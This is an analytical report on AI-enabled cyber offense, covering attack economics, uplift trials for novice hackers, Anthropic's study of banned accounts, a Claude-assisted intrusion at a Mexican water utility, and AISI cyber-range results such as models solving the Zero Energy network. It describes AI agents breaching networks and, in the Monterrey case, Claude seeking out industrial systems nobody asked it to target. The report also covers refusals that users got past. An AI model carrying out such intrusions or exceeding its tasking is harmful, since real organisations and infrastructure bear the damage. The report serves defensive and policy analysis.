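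*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) applies this argument to the Mittelstand, the small and medium-sized firms that make up much of the German economy. An agent can use a firm's website, job advertisements and supplier relationships to write a believable message to its staff. Koch therefore expects attackers to target even firms that once seemed too small to justify a tailored attack. Such firms often have nobody watching their networks at night. Koch cites a survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency in which 57% of small and medium-sized firms said that a serious cybersecurity problem would probably put them out of business.

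The argument is strongest for attacks that used to need individual attention, such as personalised rather than bulk phishing. It matters less for attacks that were already cheap. Ransomware groups found small firms by scanning the internet long before they had AI agents, and attacking those firms was already profitable. Koch's paper is also a forecast based on other people's reports, and it doesn't measure whom attackers choose.

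The Cairn campaign gives the argument only modest support. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* that NorForge thinks such attacks make smaller online shops financially viable targets for the first time. Two smaller businesses confirmed to Reuters that the hacker had compromised them. But a typical task that Fagerland translated was for shopping sites with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million, where an automated check had confirmed that customers could place orders. The hacker was still choosing victims by their likely value, and the smallest shops were not on that list. At $5 an attempt, it may have been easy to find enough bigger ones.

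A business worth £1,000 to a criminal might also stay safe because turning an attack into usable money is expensive. If negotiation and laundering cost £900, even the attacker who spends only £325 per success loses money, unless the attacker wants something easy to sell in bulk, such as payment card details.

### Expensive models and falling prices

One objection is that most criminals still can't afford the best models and the computing power to run them for long enough. Bowley made this case in the most detail, using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. It was the first model to finish AISI's 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that a newer version later finished them in six of ten. Bowley estimated that each run cost about $880, or $2,900 to $3,500 per success. An expert who took 14 hours at UK rates would have cost $1,750 to $2,625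 and been more reliable.

Both prices in this comparison look doubtful. Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus 4.6, and Bowley assumed that it also used more tokens because the later steps were harder. But AISI limited both models to 100 million tokens, and an Opus run of that length already cost $80. A Mythos run would therefore cost about $400, or about $1,300 per success, although the exact price depends on the mix of tokens the model read and wrote. AISI also estimates the human time at 20 hours rather than 14, which would raise the expert's price to between $2,500 and $3,800. On these figures, Mythos already cost about half as much as an expert, or less.

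By Bowley's figures, Opus 4.6's best run did about six hours of expert work for $80, when the expert would have charged at least $750. An attacker could therefore also save money by having the model start the work and paying a person to finish it. The savings might be smaller for criminals, who don't pay London consultancy rates.

The objection is stronger for harder targets. If each doubling of the budget buys the same small improvement, the last few points of reliability become extremely expensive, and a fivefold increase in the price per token adds to that cost. An attacker who needs the newest model and very long runs could easily spend thousands of dollars on one network. A state or a successful ransomware group could afford that, but perhaps a beginner could not.

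However, the price of any particular capability tends to fall quickly. The security company Xint asked seven generally available models to find the same critical zero-day in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The flaw was not in the models' training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, models could not find it in May 2026, but finding it cost $43 in July and $4 in September. An earlier model had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it.

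A tenfold fall in two months is striking, but it was measured on one flaw, and Xint sells AI security testing. Xint also knew there was a flaw to find. A criminal searching unfamiliar software has to pay for the searches that find nothing too, so $4 is closer to the cost of an attempt than the cost of a success. After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs a working exploit for it.

Competition between developers also lowers prices. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* compares OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at an estimated $14 per million output tokens, with DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, an open-weight model, at $0.41, or about one thirty-fourth of the price. An attacker who used the same number of tokens with either would pay less per success with the DeepSeek model unless it succeeded less than one thirty-fourth as often.

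Newer models can cost more per token than older ones. In May 2026 DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its flagship V4-Pro permanent, as Xpert.Digital reported, but the discounted price of $0.87 per million output tokens was still about twice that of the older Speciale. Attackers who are content with last year's abilities will probably pay less over time, though those who always want the best model may never do so.

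Last year's AI abilities help attackers less if defenders have since improved their security. When a model can find a flaw for $4, the software's maker can also find it for $4 and release an update. The attack then works only on those who haven't installed the update, many of them small firms that can least afford a security team.

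## Whether AI lets less skilled people attack

Finding a flaw for $4 only helps someone who can exploit it. The popular warning is largely about people who lack that skill, or lacked it until recently. The evidence about them comes from a few experiments, one AI company's records of accounts it banned, and an unusually well-documented intrusion in Mexico. The findings are mixed, partly because the AI improved so much between studies.

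### How researchers measure uplift

The simplest measure of uplift is the share of people who complete a task with AI minus the share who complete it without. If 48 of 100 people break into a test machine with AI, and 30 of 100 similar people do so without it, the uplift is 18 percentage points. Researchers usually assign people to the two groups at random, as in a drug trial, so that any difference is due to either the AI or chance.

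The result depends heavily on who takes part. A professional can often tell that a suggested command is wrong, while a beginner may spend an hour on it. The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use, since giving it nothing would make AI look more useful than it is. The tasks matter too, because a task that everybody or nobody can complete will show no uplift however good the AI is.

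*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 specialists who had run uplift studies. The specialists described problems that drug trials mostly don't have. A developer may update a model halfway through a study. Control groups are hard to keep away from AI because so much ordinary software now includes it. People also get better at using AI, so this year's beginners may not resemble next year's.

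Most of these studies are also small. The median study that the specialists discussed had 110 participants, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one that could still matter. Suppose 10,000 people want to carry out some attack, and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. Then 200 more of them would succeed. In a trial with 80 people in each group, about one person would be expected to succeed without AI and two or three with it, and a difference that small could easily be luck.

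A model that does well on its own may give a beginner very little help. The clearest example comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic code. AI models already did well on biology tests, yet 5.2% of the novices with AI completed the whole process, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

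A better design also tests the model without a person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and models alone. If a model solves 60% of the problems alone but novices using it solve only 40%, the novices are making its results worse. Without the model's own score, it might look as if AI had helped the novices a little.

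Unlike laboratory work, hacking is something an AI agent can do by itself. The score an agent gets working alone is therefore a rough guide to what a beginner could achieve by leaving it to work, if the beginner can install it, describe a goal and avoid a refusal.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

The most direct evidence on hacking comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a US research institute, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave 157 people a set of challenges, and half of them had access to AI. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. The challenges involved attacking networks and operating systems and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Three were "attack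 chains", in which participants had to carry out a series of steps to complete a whole attack.

The participants used five AI models from 2025 as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial therefore shows what a person could do with AI advice, but provides little evidence about handing the whole job to an agent.

The researchers could not reliably detect that AI helped people complete the attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was higher with AI by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, because their estimates for completing the chains were generally not statistically significant.

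A trial of this size can give only a rough estimate of how much AI helps. If 157 people were split evenly into four groups (novices and technical people, each with and without AI), each group would have about 40 people. Suppose 30% of the novices without AI finished the chain, compared with 48% of those with it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −3 to 39 percentage points, so AI might have made no difference or more than doubled the novices' success rate. These group sizes and completion rates are hypothetical, but the true uncertainty is probably about this large. The comparison between novices and technical people is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty in both groups' uplifts.

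Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were not statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, their times would have raised the AI group's average time and made AI's speed advantage look smaller.

Within the chains, novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills and enough motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), fits this explanation. It followed one computer science student who had no hacking experience but had worked with computer systems for about six years. Over almost a year,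 the student used an AI agent on contest problems and found that it made the subject easier to get into by giving an overview and some structure. The student also co-wrote the paper, so it is closer to a careful self-report than a test.

Getting more people past the first step won't produce many more successful attackers if they all fail at the fourth. But it could lead to more attempts, and some of those people might keep learning. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, which seems sensible given this result.

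Refusals also reduced the benefit of AI. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. A trial with models that never refused might have found a larger benefit. Refusals probably hinder novices most, because they have fewer ways to continue when the AI stops helping.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND published those results on 28 May 2026, and its researchers published a follow-up four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours, and almost none of them solved the harder challenges.

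The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. Unskilled attackers used to depend on more skilled programmers to write their malicious code, but an agent can write and run it on request. Sperisen and colleagues therefore think it is reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

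This is strong evidence that a person's skill had stopped mattering much on these tasks. It is weaker evidence about novices, because the researchers ran the agent themselves. They knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise a stuck process. A beginner might give up, choose a hopeless target or describe the goal badly. In one case a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so at least one run may have been quicker and cheaper than it would have been on a fresh system.

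The targets were also passive, with no defenders to notice an intrusion and respond. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests like these leave out any help AI gives defenders, and recommend adding active defenders. On a real network, a novice may not realise that their agent has set off an alarm.

Even with these reservations, the follow-up makes it a mistake to cite the first trial in December 2026 as evidence that AI does little for beginners. That trial found little uplift from chatbots from 2025, and by the time it came out, anyone could buy access to an agent that did the whole task.

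### What experienced testers gain

It is easier to show that AI makes people with some experience more productive. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, penetration testers with AI scored 66 points on average, and those without it scored 27. The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses inside the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. None of the 40 testers was a true novice. Even the least experienced pair had done practical testing before, and 26 testers were in the top two of four experience levels.

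The agent working alone scored 76, above the average of both groups, but never got into the internal network. Its points came from 22 valid findings on the exposed part of the network, where it kept working on one application. Of the 13 people with AI who got further in, 12 entered through a different application. One of them had started on the same application as the lone agent, got stuck and told the AI to switch. So people contributed mainly by deciding where to spend time, and the AI did most of the technical work.

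Some of those decisions required experience. For example, one tester noticed that an exploit was taking suspiciously long and asked the AI to investigate. Others required little. In one run, the AI reported that it had run out of options, the tester told it to continue and look more broadly, and it then broke into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A stubborn beginner could also have told the AI to continue, so not everything the humans added was expertise.

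A contest run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking exercises, suggests that skill still matters a good deal. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained considerably from AI, but less skilled teams had weaker results. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices appeared to gain more.

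Neither pattern is well established. The differences RAND found were uncertain, and the contest teams chose whether to compete with AI, so the weaker teams that chose it may have differed from the weaker teams that didn't. The two studies also used different tools and different problems. An expert has little room to improve on an easy challenge, while a hard one may be beyond a beginner even with advice, so the choice of tasks alone could produce both results.

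### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic can review how people use its Claude models, so it has some information that experiments can't provide about what criminals ask AI for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

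According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the accounts (67.3%) used AI for preparatory work such as writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, the skilled work of spreading from one compromised machine across a network. Either few of these attackers reached that stage, or those who did mostly relied on other tools.

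Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The score adds together the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact, so somebody who made working malware can score highly without any known victim. It measures how worried Anthropic should be about an account, so higher scores don't necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase.

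Skill made surprisingly little difference. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of its variation. Anthropic attributes this to AI now doing technical work for people who could not do it themselves. Guru and colleagues add that more attackers of low and medium skill were using the models in live operations by the second half of the year.

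This is plausible, but the number of techniques doesn't show how well they worked, and the evidence includes no comparison with similar people who didn't use AI. A beginner with a free hacking toolkit can also try many techniques, and an experienced programmer who asks Claude to write malware may only be saving a few hours.

The sample is also limited to people Anthropic had caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. It leaves out careful attackers who hid their purpose and anyone who used another company's model or an open-weight one. Beginners who gave up after two refused requests probably left too little to analyse. So the 67.3% found in these 832 accounts can't be treated as a share of all cybercriminals, or even of everyone who misuses Claude.

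Selection could also make the link between skill and risk look weaker than it is. Suppose investigators notice an account if it shows either great skill or very alarming behaviour. The unskilled people they catch will nearly all have behaved alarmingly, while some of the experts will have done nothing very dangerous. Skill and risk would then look almost unrelated among the banned accounts, even if they were closely linked among attackers in general. Nothing shows that Anthropic's investigators worked this way, but a low correlation among people who were caught does not establish that AI has made skill unimportant.

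### The water utility in Monterrey

In one case that appears to fit the warnings, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models between December 2025 and February 2026 to break into Mexican government organisations and steal large amounts of data. The security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to examine the attack on one victim, a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes what its analysts found in more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

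The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected that network to the utility's operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps. Nobody had asked it to look for industrial systems. It identified the server's purpose, classified it as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and compiled a list of likely passwords. It then tried them in a large automated attack on the server's login page.

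None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems another way. The simplest explanation is that the utility's password was neither the manufacturer's default nor easy to guess from information about the utility. Even a correct guess might not have caused damage, since the attacker would still have needed to work out how to misuse the equipment. Small Wars Journal's headline, *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026), makes the incident sound worse than it was.

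AI contributed a great deal to the rest of the intrusion. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for exploring networks, stealing passwords and similar work, and kept revising it when something failed. It also turned a basic system for controlling compromised machines into a professional one within two days. The GPT models analysed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish. The techniques were all publicly known, and Dragos thinks AI's main effect was to cut days or weeks of work to hours.

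Nobody has established who the attacker was, so it is unclear how much this attack shows about novices. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* states that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of operational technology and that AI supplied it. The company's longer account says only that the attacker did not demonstrate such knowledge. An expert who left the work to Claude might not have demonstrated any either.

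The attacker may have known nothing about water systems and still been an experienced hacker. Dragos counted 11 government organisations compromised in the same campaign. Claude may have made that possible for somebody with little skill, but an experienced intruder working faster than usual would have left similar evidence. The case is better evidence that AI can help an attacker enter an unfamiliar field. This worries Dragos because far more people know how to attack office networks than industrial ones. Dragos also sells monitoring for industrial networks, one of the remedies it recommends.

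American agencies have since made a stronger claim about industrial systems. In August 2026, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, warned that attackers were using AI to write tools against a common family of industrial controllers, the small computers that operate machinery. The agencies say AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop them. They don't give a measurement of this reduction or identify the attackers, who could be skilled people using AI to save time. They also judge that the attackers are probably still gathering information and developing their abilities in preparation for disruption.

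### Competent novices or more productive attackers

AI could mainly help roughly the same people launch more attacks, or it could also add new attackers, including some with motives other than money. Until early 2026, most of the evidence favoured the first possibility. The novices in RAND's study mostly failed with chatbots, and Hughes and colleagues found that, on criminal forums, AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program.

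The re-test by Sperisen and colleagues is the best reason to take the second reading seriously, because the agent solved the challenges that people had failed. A lack of hacking skill now looks like a minor obstacle to exploiting a known vulnerability on an unpatched, unmonitored system. Many real targets fit this description, since most ransomware incidents already depend on missing updates and weak passwords.

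Skill probably still matters on better-defended networks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent alone can take over 60% of badly maintained networks and 5% of well-defended ones, while an expert working with it manages 80% and 30%. A beginner who simply starts the agent would succeed three-quarters as often as the expert against badly maintained networks but only one-sixth as often against well-defended ones, so each reading would be correct for one kind of victim.

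Better agents will probably move more networks into the first category, and refusals or restricted access will likely only delay beginners. The most useful next experiment would have real beginners use a current agent to attack a network with active defenders, and compare their results with those of experts and of the agent alone. RAND's first trial included beginners and its second included the agent, but neither included defenders who could respond.

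## How much of an attack AI can carry out, and how fast

Claude Code solved each of RAND's challenges in under an hour with only simple prompts, but an attack on a whole company takes much longer. If AI can't keep going for that long, attackers need more skill, and the attack slows down whenever it has to wait for a person.

### Assistance, supervision and autonomy

AI can help a person with one stage of an attack, for instance by writing a program that the person then uses. About two-thirds of the accounts that Anthropic banned used Claude for this kind of preparatory work.

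A supervised agent runs several stages of an attack itself while a person sets the goals, checks the results and steps in when something goes wrong. The intruder at the Monterrey water utility seems to have worked this way. The penetration testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment also did, and they sometimes helped most by telling a stuck agent to try somewhere else.

In an autonomous attack, a person only states the goal. The agent has to choose a route, notice its mistakes and recover from them. The hacker who used Cairn came fairly close to this by giving agents very short instructions and leaving them to attack more than 1,200 websites. But breaking into a website is only the beginning of most serious attacks.

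The number of attacks one person can run rises fastest as AI approaches full autonomy. If AI takes over a share *a* of the working hours in an attack, the same person can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many attacks. Automating half the work doubles the number, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% by a hundred. Once nobody has to supervise, the number depends on computing power and the supply of victims. The real gains under supervision are probably smaller than these figures, because the remaining decisions often come up at awkward times, and an agent that needs an answer at 3 a.m. may have to wait until morning.

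### Six days alone on one stage

DARPA, the Pentagon research agency behind the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, held the final of a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the finalists' code and the organisers' records. The seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams, built systems that searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

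TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the systems found 54 of 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). People also quote 77% for the share found, which probably comes from dividing 54 by an earlier total of 70. Both percentages for the share found are based on flaws that the organisers had planted, so they don't measure how much AI can find in ordinary software, where nobody knows the total number of flaws.

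The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the AI models could not have seen them in training. They placed 30 of the 63 flaws in recent changes to the code, none longer than 1,407 lines, and told the systems which change to examine. The other 33 flaws could be anywhere in a program, and the biggest program had 4.9 million lines.

The 54 finds are also the combined total of seven systems, each of which may have fallen well short of 86%. Most teams combined language models with fuzzing, and one relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as suggesting inputs.

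To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. An attacker would still have to turn the crash into a working exploit, deliver it to a victim and achieve their goal once inside. The contest didn't require these later steps, and it gave more points for patches than for proofs. Its systems found and proved flaws fully autonomously but didn't carry out the other stages of an attack.

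### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which spies had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online collection of evidence, lists it as the first documented large-scale espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The attackers used Claude to split complicated attacks into smaller pieces and automated 80–90% of their operations.

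That share is Anthropic's own estimate. The company could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but much less of what they did without Claude, such as choosing the organisations or reading the stolen documents. If Anthropic missed some of that work, the true share was lower.

The share of operations AI carried out also doesn't show how much of the difficulty it handled. If AI does 90 of the 100 tasks in an intrusion, but people still have to recognise wrong results and decide which system to attack next, the intrusion may fail without them. Automating 80–90% of the hours would still have been a large change for the spies, because by the formula above, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. The campaign is good evidence that AI could run much of a real attack under supervision by late 2025, but the attack was not autonomous, because people did the remaining 10–20%.

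### How quickly AI is improving

AISI has tracked AI's progress towards autonomy with short tasks and cyber ranges. The short tasks test particular skills, such as working out what an unfamiliar program does. The ranges test whether a model can plan and sustain a long attack.

AISI estimates how long each of the short tasks would take a human expert. It then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not the model's speed, so Sonnet 4.5 might need two minutes or an hour for a task that takes an expert 16 minutes.

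In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Doubling every 4.7 months multiplies the horizon by 5.9 over a year, compared with 2.8 for doubling every eight months.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either rate predicted. Getting from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the February rate. But Mythos Preview appeared roughly half a year after Sonnet 4.5 and completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

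Six tasks are very few, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours, so the test had become too easy to show how far the best models could go. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the maximum in its range tests. This made the results comparable over time but understated what newer models could do. The general pace still seems fairly solid, because leaving out any one model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

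Other groups have found similar rates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus tested ten security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from general programming figures published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The tasks and methods differ, so small differences between these estimates mean little.

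Progress on the ranges was just as quick. No publicly released model had completed AISI's 32-step corporate network before April 2026. By July four had, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Both ranges were small, had no active defences and gave the agent a way in. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that, over the same summer, models from four large American developers reached real systems during security evaluations.

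### Why long attacks used to fail

An agent that makes occasional mistakes can do well on short tasks and still fail most long attacks. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, it completes a 32-step attack on a network like AISI's only about 19% of the time. If it learns to notice and correct four out of five of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and it completes the attack about 72% of the time, even though it is no better at getting a step right the first time.

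This is only an illustration, but it shows why a modest improvement in recovering from errors can turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. It also fits the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, which described agents that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and could not recover from simple errors without help.

### Zero Energy

AISI built harder ranges after Mythos Preview finished the 32-step one. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network had stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and followed many practices that experts recommend to real companies.

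The main difference was that AISI tried to make the Zero Energy network secure, whereas in earlier ranges it had deliberately left a chain of weaknesses for the agent to find. The models then looked for weaknesses AISI had missed. To solve the range, a model had to compromise the network without human help.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

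GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. If its true success rate had been below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. In April, by comparison, Mythos Preview finished a much easier range in three of ten attempts. However, all 12 runs used the same network, and a single serious mistake in its design could have let the model in every time, so the runs don't show how often it would succeed on other networks.

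The fastest run, which got the most attention in news reports, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but it was not typical. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. By these medians, both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

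Some reports also compared the five hours with the five months AISI needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time taken to set a test with the time taken to pass it. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network, and without one it is hard to say how much faster than people the models were.

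AISI was most surprised that the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in real software the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used programs and mobile devices. This finding makes it less likely that the models succeeded on Zero Energy only by recognising familiar weaknesses.

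OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk scale. One criterion for that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported the rating. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had not expected any model to solve the range until 2027.

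### Absent defences and a head start

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack, so a model could set off an alarm and carry on. AISI therefore draws no conclusion about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so the test measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

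AISI also set up the range incorrectly, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it intended, although they still had no login credentials. In effect, they started like intruders who already had a foothold. The results are therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from outside.

When the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on a simulated network, only Claude Mythos broke in from outside without credentials and then took control of the whole domain, the system that manages a company's accounts and computers. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* adds that the order of the models changed when Booz Allen paired a low-ranked one with extra software. A model may therefore fail a test like this more because of its tools than because of its own ability.

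Zero Energy was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It was probably easier to attack in some ways, because an intruder had less to explore. But the lack of employees probably made it harder, since nobody could approve a fraudulent login request or leave a password in a shared document. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems right for the models' technical ability. It is less clearly right for their chances against a company with an alert security team, because nobody was defending Zero Energy.

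The absence of defenders matters more when attacks are fast. If detection took 14 days, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, either Astra model could typically have finished attacking a network like Zero Energy long before anyone noticed. But the intruders in those cases were mostly people trying to avoid notice, and an agent that runs thousands of commands in a night may be much easier to spot. A company with someone on duty at night might stop it within minutes, but if nobody checks the alerts until Monday morning, an attack that began on Friday evening might have ended on Saturday.

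### What the NCSC concluded

The NCSC responded the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' summary, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC considered the result a significant increase in capability but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation.

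The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. Companies that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a basic government-backed security standard, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework would be the most exposed. The NCSC also expected such attacks to be detectable, which helps only organisations that monitor their networks and can respond in time.

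This seems a fair reading of the evidence. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and both Astra models still solved it in every run that finished. A network that lacks the basics is therefore unlikely to be harder for them to attack, unless it is larger or has people defending it. The NCSC did not estimate the proportion of networks at risk, and a test on one network could not have provided that estimate.

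The NCSC's advice was mostly familiar. Organisations should take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, replace old systems that they cannot update or monitor, and use stronger logins. The notable change is that the NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems that face the internet within hours rather than days. It also said that a company's cyber risk analysis was probably out of date if it was done in 2025 or earlier.

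### Earlier statements that no longer hold

Several statements about the limits of AI went out of date during 2026. In February the International AI Safety Report said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. In April Mythos Preview finished a long attack on a weakly defended network, though not reliably. By November two models could reliably finish one on a much better-secured network, so the statement is no longer true of all AI systems.

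*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested agents on a set of simulated networks, reached a similar conclusion in June. It found that the best systems were still "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed less obvious ways in, performed inconsistently across runs, and struggled with long sequences of steps once inside a network. The Astra models showed none of these weaknesses on Zero Energy, where they found routes that nobody had planted and succeeded in every completed run. But the agents in *AgentCyberRange* also left warning signs when the network had defences, and the Zero Energy results give no reason to think that newer models have stopped doing this.

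Claims about what AI can do depend on which model was tested. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve Zero Energy, and someone who had tested only that model would have concluded, four months after its release, that AI could not solve it.

The International AI Safety Report also said that nobody had reported a real-world attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. The Cairn campaign weakens that claim, since agents broke into more than 100 real sites with very little direction, making roughly 60 attempts a day. The campaign does not quite disprove the claim, because a person still decided what kinds of site to attack, and it is unclear whether the agents did much more than break in.

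## Which criminals, terrorists and states can obtain the capability

AISI tested the Astra models with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. An attacker who wants the same help has to get around the safeguards or wait for another developer to release a similar model without them. How long that takes is fairly well measured, but it is much harder to tell what a ransomware gang, a jihadist group or an intelligence service would do with the model.

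### Four routes to a capable model

Most people use AI through a public service. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can screen requests, train the model to refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model. These controls are imperfect. The spies whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 had used Claude extensively before the company stopped them, which it could do because their requests passed through its systems.

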